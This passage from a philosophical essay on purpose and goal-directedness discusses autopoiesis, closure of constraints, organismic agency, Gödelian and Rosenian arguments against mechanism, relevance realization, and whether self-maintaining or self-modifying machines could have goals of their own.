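| Searle | Causal powers like those by which brains produce intentionality | Not through its program alone; it depends on what the robot is made of |
| Haugeland | Caring about the outcome | Only if it minds what happens to it |
| Millikan | Control states with a history of selection for what they bring about | Its functions come from its builders' purposes, unless its design descends from robots selected for their effects |
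| Dretske | Inner states that guide behaviour because of what they have come to indicate through learning | Not when new, but possibly after some years of experience |
| Dennett | Behaviour that is much easier to predict by treating the system as a rational agent | Yes, as much as its owner does |

These accounts differ most over the robot that lets another robot talk it out of its mission. If its purposes are only its owner's, it has broken down, like a watch that runs backwards. Millikan can agree that it has failed at what it was built for, and add that people who decide not to have children also fail at what selection built them for. Dennett would say that the robot now wants something else, and would predict its next move from that new goal. His prediction would probably be right, though the sleeper might reasonably care more about how to change the robot's mind.

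## Self-maintenance as the source of an organism's goals

The sleeper's robot has to find fuel, but it does not have to build itself. If it runs out of fuel, someone could refuel it fifty years later, whereas nobody can restart an animal that has starved. Hans Jonas, who accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with having one, thought this difference explains why organisms have goals of their own. Biologists and philosophers have since tried to combine his idea with Kant's description of the tree in a scientific theory of purpose.

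### Metabolism and concern

Jonas started from metabolism, the chemical turnover by which an organism takes in matter, builds it into its body and gets rid of waste. A stone remains the same stone because its matter stays put, whereas an organism survives only by replacing its matter. Jonas remarked that an organism that has become identical with the sum of its matter is dead. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, present his reasoning roughly as follows:

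1. An organism keeps its form while its matter changes, so it does not depend on any particular matter.
2. It does depend on a constant supply of new matter.
3. It exists only because of what it does, and it dies if it stops.
4. Its existence is therefore at stake in what it does, and things around it are good or bad for it.
5. Even the simplest organism therefore has a point of view.

The first three steps are ordinary biology, apart from exceptions such as dormant spores. The fourth is ambiguous. Oxygen is "good for" a fire in the sense that the fire goes out without it, but nobody thinks that going out matters to the fire. Jonas needs the stronger sense, in which things matter *to* the organism, because the last step does not follow otherwise.

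He had a separate argument for the stronger sense. People are organisms, and they know from experience what it is like to need something and strive for it. When we watch a bacterium swim away from a poison, we recognise a struggle like our own, because "life can only be known by life". Weber and Varela accept this argument, and also suggest that being alive gives us the direct grasp of organisms that Kant thought no human mind could have.

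Our own experience is good evidence that some organisms have goals that matter to them, but it is much weaker evidence that bacteria do. People have brains, which bacteria lack. Most of what keeps a person alive also happens without the person feeling anything, as when the kidneys filter blood, so a bacterium may maintain itself without feeling anything at all.

### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela arrived at a similar picture of life from cell biology. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components must do two things:

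- They continually regenerate the network that produces them.
- They make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane stops the ingredients of metabolism from drifting away. Reproduction is not part of the definition of autopoiesis. A mule's cells are autopoietic even though the mule has no offspring. Von Neumann's machine can build another machine but never rebuilds itself, so it is not autopoietic.

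Maturana and Varela at first called living things "autopoietic machines" and denied that organisms have purposes, which they thought existed only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, published the year after he died, he and Weber argue that autopoiesis gives an organism two purposes, to maintain its own identity and to make sense of its surroundings in light of that need. Sucrose, for instance, has significance as food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to sustain itself.

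The definition of autopoiesis had hardly changed in the meantime, so it cannot by itself establish that organisms have purposes. Weber and Varela reach that conclusion by adding Jonas's claim that a system that produces itself is concerned for its own existence. Someone who rejects this claim can accept the definition and still hold, as Varela once did, that organisms have no purposes.

The definition also fits single cells best. Weber and Varela say that an animal is not an autopoietic unit in the way its cells are, and that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. The theory therefore applies more clearly to bacteria, whose goals are disputed, than to dogs, whose goals hardly anyone doubts. The theory also leaves out Kant's tree, which has no nervous system.

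### How things can go better or worse

Two hypothetical cells each have an energy reserve of 20 units and use 2 units a minute. One is in a place with little food and takes in 1 unit a minute, so it will die in 20 minutes. The other takes in 3 and is thriving. Both are producing themselves at this moment, so both satisfy the definition of autopoiesis equally well.

Di Paolo (2005) pointed out this gap in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so it distinguishes the living from the dead but not better from worse. A system might survive bad conditions for some time without registering that they are bad. Di Paolo therefore added the requirement of adaptivity. An adaptive system registers when it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive and changes course before it gets there. The cell in the poor spot is adaptive if its falling reserve makes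 it swim elsewhere. Adding adaptivity makes sense of degrees of success and of states like illness and recovery.

Adaptivity is a form of negative feedback. People set the targets of thermostats and homeostats, but nobody chose a cell's limit, which is the point at which it runs out of energy and ceases to exist. That limit explains both where the cell's target comes from and why missing it leaves the cell worse off, neither of which the feedback equation showed.

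The popular example of a bacterium swimming toward sugar fits Di Paolo's account less well than its defenders suggest. *E. coli* steers mainly by receptors for chemicals outside it. Chemists can trigger these receptors with substances that don't feed the cell, and the receptors don't detect its own energy reserve. Another receptor, Aer, responds to the state of the cell's energy-producing chemistry, and steering by Aer is much closer to what Di Paolo had in mind. The sugar receptors are useful because sugar fed the bacterium's ancestors, so even this simple case needs natural selection as part of its explanation.

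### Closure of constraints

An autopoietic system must produce itself, but "produce itself" can sound as mysterious as Kant's "cause and effect of itself". In 2015 the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio tried to make it precise. They count a structure as a constraint on a process, over a given stretch of time, if

1. the process would run differently without the structure, and
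2. the process leaves the structure unchanged over that time.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up because it affects the reaction and comes out of it intact, unlike the sugar, which the reaction uses up. Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the timescale, since an enzyme that is stable for the milliseconds of a reaction may still need replacing within a day.

One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. A simplified cell shows how three constraints can meet the definition:

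| Constraint | Process it channels | What keeps it in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | Linking amino acids into proteins | The membrane, which holds in the materials for new ribosomes |
| An enzyme | Turning small molecules into lipids | The ribosomes, which make the enzyme |
| Membrane | The passage of molecules in and out | The enzyme, which makes the membrane's lipids |

If a drug blocks the enzyme, the existing membrane keeps working for a while but gradually becomes leaky. The materials for ribosomes then escape, and the cell can no longer replace the enzyme either. A real cell has thousands of constraints that depend on one another in the same way. Closure requires the cell to make its own ribosomes and lipids, but not its own food, since food is not a constraint. SpudCell lacks this closure because it gets both its ribosomes and its lipids from its researchers.

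A car engine comes close to maintaining itself, since it drives an oil pump and the oil protects it from wear. But the pump doesn't make or repair any part of the engine. It only limits the damage that running causes, and the engine and pump would both last longer with the engine off.

Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, use closure to restate the difference between the two kinds of purposiveness. Organisms and artefacts both exist partly because of what they do, since nobody would make watches if they did not tell the time. But a watch's effects contribute to its existence only through a watchmaker who already has goals, whereas an organism's effects do so through processes within the organism. They conclude that we may legitimately regard an organism's conditions of existence as the goal of its activity.

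The argument from closure gives a good reason for tying an organism's goals to the organism itself and not to an observer. Judging an organism's activity as success or failure requires a standard, and survival is the only standard on which the activity itself depends. A thermostat has no such standard, so the householder has to supply one. But the argument does not show that anything matters to the organism in the way that thirst matters to a person.

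Unlike Millikan's theory, this one does not depend on history. The lightning-made duplicate of Davidson has closure from its first second, so it already has functions and goals when it reaches for a glass of water.

### Flames, hurricanes and the water cycle

Requiring closure excludes some processes that merely keep going. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back, but it doesn't maintain the sun, the mountains or gravity, which determine where it goes. Gambarotto and Mossio therefore deny that the water cycle has a purpose.

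Closure requires at least two constraints that maintain each other. A candle flame creates its own air current but doesn't make its wick, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Kant's demand for parts that produce one another excluded the flame in much the same way.

A hurricane is a harder case. Water evaporates from the warm sea, rises and condenses, releasing heat that drives the air upwards. More air then flows in along the surface and evaporates more water. One could describe the inflowing wind and the ring of cloud around the eye as two constraints that maintain each other. A defender could plausibly reply that they are a single circulation described in two ways, but Montévil and Mossio's definition includes no rule for counting constraints. Whether a hurricane has closure therefore depends partly on how an observer divides it up, although the theory was supposed to make goals independent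 of observers.

### What makes something an agent

A cell could have closure and still just drift. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that an agent must meet three conditions:

1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so an observer does not have to decide where it ends.
2. **Asymmetry.** It sometimes changes its relation to its surroundings, instead of only undergoing changes that they impose.
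3. **Normativity.** It makes these changes according to a norm of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

A sleeping cat that someone carries into another room lacks the asymmetry because it isn't the source of its movement. During a seizure, a person's own muscles throw out an arm, but the movement isn't an attempt at anything, so there is no norm by which it succeeds or fails. A bacterium that swims away when its energy runs low meets all three conditions. A thermostat system arguably meets the asymmetry condition because it changes the room's temperature, but it fails the other two because an engineer decides whether the "system" includes the boiler and a householder supplies the norm by setting the temperature.

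López-Díaz and Gershenson think that even these conditions run several things together, and they separate four:

| Condition | What the system does | Example of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints that keep it going | A vortex, which depends on constraints it does not make |
| Goal-directedness | Corrects disturbances in ways that favour its survival | A machine with a target that a designer chose |
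| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings ahead of time, through an internal organisation that it makes and revises | A regulator with sensors and variables that a designer chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes which variables, sensors and actions matter to it | A system that only adjusts numbers within a fixed set |

Their definition of "goal-directedness" is narrower than the behavioural one, under which the thermostat qualified. They also reserve "agency" for systems that anticipate, so a cell that only repaired damage after it occurred would have goals without being an agent. They do not present the four conditions as stages that every system goes through in order.

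Separating the conditions makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Two people may agree about everything a thermostat does and disagree about whether it is goal-directed, only because they disagree about whether a target set from outside counts. But the separation doesn't settle which condition a system must meet to have a genuine goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson define goals in terms of survival, which doesn't explain some of what animals and people do very well.

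### Parents that die for their young

In many octopus species, the female lays eggs only once. She guards and cleans them for weeks or months, stops eating, and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 the American researcher Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands near the eyes from brooding females. The females then abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. The mother therefore dies because her own glands stop her from feeding herself, not because her self-regulation fails.

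A brooding octopus guards her eggs effectively, so it seems wrong to say that she is failing badly and that Wodinsky's surgery cured her. Yet that description follows if an organism's goal is to maintain itself. The theory of selected functions avoids this problem, because mothers that guarded their eggs left more descendants.

Mossio and two colleagues answered in 2011 that parent and offspring can count as a single self-maintaining organisation lasting more than one generation. Reproduction then contributes to maintaining that organisation, as the heart contributes to maintaining a body. This works as an account of what reproductive organs are for, but it is much weaker as an account of goals, because it assigns the goal to a series of animals when a single octopus chases off a hungry fish.

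Jonas would have rejected survival as the standard. He argued that if lasting a long time were the point, life should never have begun, since a rock lasts longer than any animal. For him, what matters is the kind of existence that continues. An octopus that eats well and ignores her eggs would last longer, but perhaps not as the kind of thing an octopus is. This reply is more attractive, but it undermines the original argument, in which the danger of death was supposed to show what is good or bad for an organism. Now something else has to show which way of life is worth that danger. For the octopus, the obvious candidate is her evolutionary history, because self-maintenance can explain why she has a stake in eating but not why she stops, which selection explains.

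### Goals that have nothing to do with survival

People do things that don't help keep them alive, such as going on hunger strike, smoking and spending years on chess problems. *On nature and normativity* (Moss and Nicholson, 2012) describes an attempt by the philosopher Wayne Christensen to account for such behavior. He starts from the norms of a self-maintaining organism and uses thought experiments to extend them to people's reasons for acting.

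In their 2025 preprint *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look instead for a second kind of self-maintenance, in behaviour. A habit maintains itself through repetition. Each time someone takes the same route home, the route becomes easier to take without thinking, which makes them more likely to take it again. They grant that a single habit is more like a parasite than a self. But a person has a large web of habits that support or obstruct one another, and some actions keep the web together while others threaten it. They argue that this gives behaviour norms of its own, which depend on the body's survival but do not reduce to it.

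In their account, a goal is a second-order constraint. Habits and skills channel movements, and a goal channels the habits and skills. While someone is looking for her keys, the goal of finding them determines which of her many habits come into play, such as patting her pockets or checking the door, and it ceases to do so once she has them. They require three things of behaviour with a real goal:

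- It starts as an action towards that goal.
- It compensates for obstacles along the way or switches to another method.
- It ends in a way that makes sense, because she finds the keys, goes on looking or gives up for a reason.

Their test case is a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget observed in babies of about nine months. An adult hides a toy several times under cover A, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it under cover B while the baby watches, and the baby reaches for A again. For Barandiaran and Rama, the baby meets the requirements for having a goal, and the error is a failure to coordinate the goal of getting the toy with the habit of reaching to A, not just a failure to get the toy. Their account has an advantage here over a theory that traces all norms to metabolism, because missing the toy does the baby's body no harm.

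Habits can also explain the hunger striker, whose political commitments may hold together more of her life than eating does. But a web of habits has no endpoint as clear as death. A heavy smoker who wants to quit is trying to break up part of her own web, and a religious convert may replace most of it and be glad. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the rest of the web benefits, or that a new web has formed, but it is hard to see what would decide between these descriptions. Habits cover many more goals than metabolism does, but metabolism provides a clearer standard, because whether a cell has survived doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

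### Is any of this testable?

In 2025 the philosopher James DiFrisco and the biologist Richard Gawne objected that talk of biological agency has given experimenters nothing they can use. They think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same behaviour better. If "agency" is just a name for flexible behaviour that nobody has yet explained, it repeats the mistake of Blumenbach's formative drive.

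López-Díaz and Gershenson take the charge seriously and propose a procedure. Researchers first say which behaviour they want to explain and where they think the system's boundary lies. They list the constraints involved, noting which the system makes and which come from outside. Then they disable a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around its loss. If the system can't, or if the experimenter was supplying the constraint all along, the claim of closure is weaker.

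They also suggest several measurements. One scores a system on its interpreters, their term for the parts that connect a signal to its effect, as ribosomes connect genetic instructions to proteins. Each interpreter gets a weight for how much the system's survival depends on it. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to interpreters that the system makes itself and that demonstrably work. Suppose a cell has three working interpreters, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and makes all of them except the first, its ribosomes. Its score is (3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5. An ordinary thermostat would score zero, because it makes none of its parts.

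Researchers could carry out these tests, so the complaint that closure has no testable content fails. López-Díaz and Gershenson admit that the measurements do not yet amount to a complete experimental programme, and the results will depend on where researchers draw the boundary and how they assign the weights. Nor do the tests answer DiFrisco and Gawne in full, because they would show only whether a system regenerates its own constraints. The claim that such a system has goals for that reason is philosophical, and someone who thinks evolved feedback explains everything could accept every result and still reject it. That doesn't make the claim empty, since we shouldn't expect experiments to settle Millikan's theory or Dennett's either.

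### Machines with something to lose

Most versions of the theory allow for artificial systems with goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that closure does not depend on what a system is made of, and that a synthetic system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had norms tied to its own survival and could anticipate. Jonas held that only living things have metabolism, but a machine that continually rebuilt itself out of outside matter would meet his description of life. The biologist Robert Rosen, by contrast, tried to prove that no machine could have the closure that organisms have. The theory does exclude nearly every existing machine, because people make the parts, do the repairs and choose the targets.

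In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have to look after themselves. They observed that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Man and Damasio recommended making robots vulnerable, whereas engineers usually try to make them tougher. The robot would have a soft body full of sensors, so that it could register strain or damage anywhere, and it would have to keep its internal state within safe limits. It would also learn which sights and sounds tend to precede harm. They thought such a machine might have an equivalent of feelings, which would give it a reason to care what it did.

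A soft robot of this kind would meet part of Di Paolo's requirement. If a tear in its skin could permanently disable it, the limit it avoids would depend on its own body rather than on a value set by its designer. But avoiding damage is different from self-production. The robot would not make its own skin, and unless it could also repair itself, it would just be a fragile machine that avoids damage. The robots that Wyder and colleagues built from magnetic bars can replace a lost part, but the goal of replacing it comes from a human operator.

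The account based on habits has weaker requirements. In 2000 Di Paolo simulated robots that steered towards lights. Their artificial nerve cells changed their connections whenever the cells became too active or not active enough. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the robots turned away from the lights. After a long period of readjustment, some of them approached lights again, although nothing in their development had prepared them for the swap. Like the homeostat, these robots kept within limits that a person had set, but they recovered a way of behaving. If a web of such behaviours could be enough for goals, a machine might have goals of its own without any metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama do not make that claim, since the webs they describe belong to living bodies.

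In 2022, Man, Damasio and the computer scientist Hartmut Neven tested a version of vulnerability in software. They trained a neural network to classify pictures of digits or clothes, and let its classifications raise or lower its own learning rate. A network that misclassified the pictures could damage its own ability to learn. When they kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

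The result is some evidence that vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but weak evidence that the network had a stake in the outcome. The researchers decided which pictures would help or harm the network, and the harm was a change to a stored number. They could have saved that number beforehand and restored it after a bad run, which nobody can do for a starved animal.

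## Arguments that life and thought exceed any algorithm

Some critics think no computer could have goals the way organisms do, even one that looked after itself, because organisms or minds do something that no algorithm can do. An algorithm here is any procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. If these critics are right, neither faster hardware nor better programming will give a computer such goals.

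### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a program can check every proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that covers simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F. This is the negation of G, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

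The British philosopher J. R. Lucas used this against mechanism in 1961:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, a premise that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes from his paper.
2. Any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

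Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

The third premise is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. The mathematician does better than F only if she also knows that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a system that reproduced all of her mathematical reasoning would be far more complicated, and she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent. Putnam had already made this criticism of an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

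In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas argued that if the mechanist can't vouch for the machine's consistency, it "just does not qualify as a plausible representation" of a mind. An inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 2 and 2 make 5. But people contradict themselves without believing everything, because they withdraw a claim when they notice the conflict, and a program could do the same. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way round Gödel's theorem.

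In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose argued more cautiously that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound procedure to find mathematical truths, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) recounts. A sound procedure never yields a falsehood. Mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without knowing what it is. Penrose thought that the procedures available to them ought to be knowable. But people follow the grammar of their native language without being able to write it down, so it is unclear why mathematicians must be able to know the procedures they use.

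Penrose also offered an argument meant to avoid this difficulty. Suppose I am the system F. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound, and that F together with the supposition "I am F" is sound too. The Gödel sentence of this enlarged system must then be true, and the enlarged system can't prove it. Yet I have just derived it from the same supposition, so I can't be F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the reasoner's certainty of being sound leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. This is a good reply, because a human mathematician would have to give up that certainty as well.

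*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, though they disagree about where the mistake lies. Gödel more cautiously held that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human being could solve. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) adds that Gödel accepted that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning, although he believed that human thought was superior.

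*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further than the usual reply to Lucas by claiming that arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if this means showing, for each derivation, that it contains no contradiction. It concedes that Gödel's single consistency sentence remains unprovable, so its claim depends on accepting that definition. The usual reply does not require this result.

Even a successful Gödelian argument would have little bearing on goals. A dog cannot follow Gödel's proof, but it still wants its dinner.

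### Rosen's circle of causes

Robert Rosen's argument applies to every organism, including bacteria. In the late 1950s, he started from the fact that enzymes wear out. Something in the cell must replace them, but whatever replaces them also wears out, which seems to require an endless series of replacers.

Rosen described the problem in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a marble statue is the marble, and its efficient cause is the sculptor. Similarly, when the enzyme glucokinase adds a phosphate group to glucose, the glucose is a material cause and the enzyme an efficient cause. Rosen represented this as a mathematical function, b = f(a), with a as the material and f as whatever transforms it. His metabolism-repair systems have three such functions:

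| Function | What it does | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| f, "metabolism" | Turns food, A, into the cell's products, B | Φ, working on B |
| Φ, "repair" | Uses B to make a new f | B, working on f |
| B, "replication" | Uses f to make a new Φ | f, working on A |

Rosen's names are misleading, because "repair" means replacing worn-out catalysts and "replication" has nothing to do with having offspring. In *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006) call repair "replacement" and replication "organisational invariance".

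The third row of the table stops the regress by giving the products of metabolism a second role. This works only under a strict condition. Suppose, using numbers in place of chemicals, that B is 3 and f is 12, and that Φ must turn 3 into 12. If Φ can be any function, it might multiply by 4 or add 9, so knowing B and f doesn't determine it. If only multiplication is allowed, Φ must be "multiply by 4". Letelier and colleagues show that Rosen needs a restriction of this kind, and that he had allowed far too many possible metabolisms. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) likewise objects that the third function does not follow from the other two, and proposes postulating instead that organisms have it.

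A system of this kind takes in materials from outside but makes everything that transforms them, so it is closed to efficient causation. The idea resembles closure of constraints, and *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) describes it as uncontroversial. The controversy is about Rosen's inference, in his 1991 book *Life Itself*, that a closed system must have models no Turing machine can simulate.

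### Where Rosen's proof goes wrong

Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstruct the proof. It uses a variant of the system in which f does two jobs, making B from A and making Φ from B. In outline:

1. A complete description of the states of a mechanism's parts is a complete description of the mechanism.
2. In a mechanism, each function belongs to a separate part.
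3. If the closed system were a mechanism, f would therefore consist of two parts, one for each job.
4. Φ would have to make both parts of f, so Φ would need two parts as well.
5. Something would then have to make both parts of Φ, which requires a further division, and so on without end.
6. Therefore no mechanism is closed to efficient causation.

Rosen also held that a computer can simulate only mechanisms, so it would follow that no computer can simulate an organism.

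Chu and Ho reject the second step. They imagine a grid of squares, like von Neumann's, with a machine running in the left half and nothing in the right. Some square on the left helps to carry out a function. If the machine runs in the right half instead, that same square is blank and does nothing. What a part does therefore depends on the rest of the system, even in a machine. If ordinary machines don't have one function per part, the lack of this property in organisms can't show that they aren't machines.

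Rosen's proof assumes, as Descartes and Driesch did, that a machine needs a separate part for each job. Ordinary computers provide a simpler counterexample, since the Atari chip used many of the same transistors for all three games.

Rosen's defender A. H. Louie declared Chu and Ho's argument "null and void", and they answered him in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), Chu and Ho concluded that nobody had created a convincing living system inside a computer or given a solid argument that it was impossible.

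A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, therefore tried to construct what Rosen said was impossible. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In this notation the same expression can be a function, the input to a function or its result, which suits Rosen's circle. Writing two expressions side by side means applying the first to the second, so the three rows of the table become

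fA = B  ΦB = f  Bf = Φ

Substituting the first and third equations into the second leaves only f and A:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Let G be the operation that takes any x to ((xA)x)(xA). The problem is now to find an f such that f = Gf. A standard trick is to let W be the function that takes any x to G(xx). Applying W to itself gives WW = G(WW), so f = WW is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. In effect, f is a program that outputs B, which outputs Φ, which outputs f again.

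The computation never halts, because each f unfolds into another. Rosen had defined a simulable function as one for which a Turing machine halts with the answer. Mossio and colleagues grant that his proof might be formally correct on that definition, but object that the definition excludes an essential part of the theory of computation. Halting would also be an odd requirement for simulating an organism, which doesn't stop when it reaches an answer.

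Their solution proves only that a computable closed system exists. It doesn't resemble metabolism, and they point out that Rosen's own equations are biologically doubtful, since cells don't make nucleic acids out of enzymes. In *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues took a more chemical approach and implemented a simple metabolism-repair system on a computer.

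Some authors still defend a version of Rosen's claim. *Closing the Loop* (2024) argues that his real point is that models that compute one step at a time cannot capture self-reference. But the lambda calculus can run on an ordinary sequential machine, so the construction also answers this version, at least for Rosen's equations. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that no mechanism can have closure, and describes a mechanism as a system whose organisation comes from outside. That description makes the conclusion nearly true by definition, and the conclusion does not show what a program can or cannot calculate.

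Mossio and colleagues suspect that a full model of life may be non-computable for another reason, such as the chaotic dynamics inside cells, though they admit they have no formal argument. Even if they are right, this wouldn't explain why organisms have goals, since the weather is also chaotic and has none.

### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that organisms can find uses for things in ways that algorithms cannot. One of Kauffman's standard examples is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The possible uses depend on what else is available and what someone is trying to do, so nobody can list them all. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since knowing that a screwdriver turns screws does not reveal that it can spear fish. They concluded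 that an algorithm cannot find genuinely new uses as organisms do, because it works within a space of possibilities fixed in advance.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can find a use for an object without having a list of uses. It could work out from the screwdriver's shape and stiffness, and the softness of a fish, that the screwdriver would pierce the fish, even if nobody had mentioned spears. A program can even, trivially, list every use that anyone could describe, by printing all possible strings of letters in order of length. Almost all of them would be nonsense, so the hard part is recognising the few worth trying.

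### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, focus on this harder problem. They call an organism's world large because it has no definite list of features and most problems in it are ill-defined. An algorithm has a small world, which its programmer has already divided into symbols and rules. In their example, which properties of water are relevant depends on the organism swimming in it. For a paramecium, which is single-celled, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity and needs a body shape that lets water flow past.

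Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before an agent can apply a rule, even a rule of thumb, it must pick out the features of its situation that matter.
2. No list can contain every feature that might matter, and the relevant ones have no property in common across all situations.
3. An algorithm that searched for the relevant features would need a limited set of features to search, and choosing that set would be another problem of relevance.
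4. Therefore no algorithm can fully capture how agents decide what is relevant.
5. Organisms do decide what is relevant, so their agency is not, at bottom, computation.

The regress in the third step would also trap organisms if they had to choose what to consider before considering anything. A bacterium avoids it by responding to a small number of chemicals for which it has inherited receptors, because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them. A program can also start with responses already in place, from a designer, selection or training.

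Jaeger and colleagues could object that someone else still supplied the program's frame, just as they argue that people indirectly supply the frame in machine learning. But this is the old objection that a machine's purposes come from outside, and it doesn't show that the task is beyond computation.

The word "fully" in the fourth step also sets a standard that organisms don't meet. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot eat, and people often overlook important things. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic part of the process, and claim only that algorithms will always miss something. If organisms always miss something too, their claim gives no reason to think that organisms do more than an algorithm could. Their comparison with Gödel's theorem doesn't give one either, because the theorem limits formal systems without showing that anything else is free of that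 limit.

### Fixed categories

The arguments about uses and relevance are much stronger against programs that cannot revise their categories. A program that represents a screwdriver only as a "tool for screws" will never use it as a spear. Being able to revise categories is part of what López-Díaz and Gershenson call open-endedness.

Koutroufinis (2017), in *Organism, Machine, Process*, makes a similar complaint about mathematical models of cells. In such a model, the next state depends on the present state and on parameters, such as the activity of an enzyme, that the modeller sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. A living cell changes its enzymes' activity constantly. The modeller can make that activity a variable with its own equation, but the new equation will also have fixed parameters, so Koutroufinis can repeat the complaint. If the modeller keeps adding equations, though,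 the fixed parameters could eventually be quantities such as the charge of the electron, which no cell can change either.

A program's rules can likewise stay fixed at one level while its categories change at another. The self-copying programs that arose from random bytes used a fixed set of commands, but nobody had designed them to copy themselves. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented a more ambitious case, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This coding program proposes changes to its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. Its score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Among other changes, it improved its file-editing tools and began to generate several solutions and choose between them.

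The researchers had not specified those improvements, so the program was not confined to methods they had written. It may still have drawn on similar tools described in the text its language model was trained on. People chose the programming problems and the rule for selecting versions, and the language model stayed the same throughout. The experiment shows that an algorithm can revise how it works on a problem, but not that it can decide for itself which problems matter.

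### Simulating a process and carrying it out

A program simulates a process if it predicts what the process will do, and instantiates the process if running the program is a case of the process actually happening. A simulated storm produces no rain, so the simulation does not instantiate a storm. But simulating some processes also instantiates them. A program that goes through the steps of a valid proof has produced a proof, so Lucas and Penrose had to argue that some mathematical reasoning is beyond any program.

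As with a nerve cell's voltage, simulating the process successfully does not show that it *is* a computation. Jaeger and colleagues add that Turing's theory began as a model of people calculating by rote, not of the physical world. But a process that is not a computation may still be possible to simulate. Even if fermentation is not a computation, a computer may be able to predict how much alcohol a vat will contain.

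The distinction preserves part of Rosen's argument. Drawing on Rosen's own separation of models from simulations, Mossio and colleagues note that only the reading head of a Turing machine transforms anything, and that no program builds the head that runs it. In a simulated cell, the enzymes and ribosomes are stored data. They "make" one another only in the sense that the processor changes some numbers according to others, and the simulated cell doesn't make or repair the processor. Simulating closure therefore doesn't make the computer itself closed. This would be true even of a perfect simulation, so it doesn't depend on Rosen's claim that closure can't be computed.

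Whether simulating a goal is enough for having one depends on what a goal is. On Dennett's view, a program that reliably steers a real robot to a real charger has the goal of getting there, because its behaviour fits the pattern of pursuing that goal. Jonas thought goals require self-production, which would mean the program has none, however well it steers. Neither view depends on organisms doing something uncomputable.

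That premise would not rule out artificial organisms either, since not every artefact is a computer running a program. If a later version of SpudCell made its own ribosomes and all the other components that carry out its processes, it would be closed to efficient causation whether or not a Turing machine could predict its behaviour.

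## The dispute over whether cells and organisms are machines

If a synthetic cell ever made all its own working parts, Nicholson would say that it wasn't a machine, but the biologist Michael Levin and the computer scientist Joshua Bongard would say that it was, and that critics such as Nicholson have an outdated idea of what machines can be.

### Eleven differences

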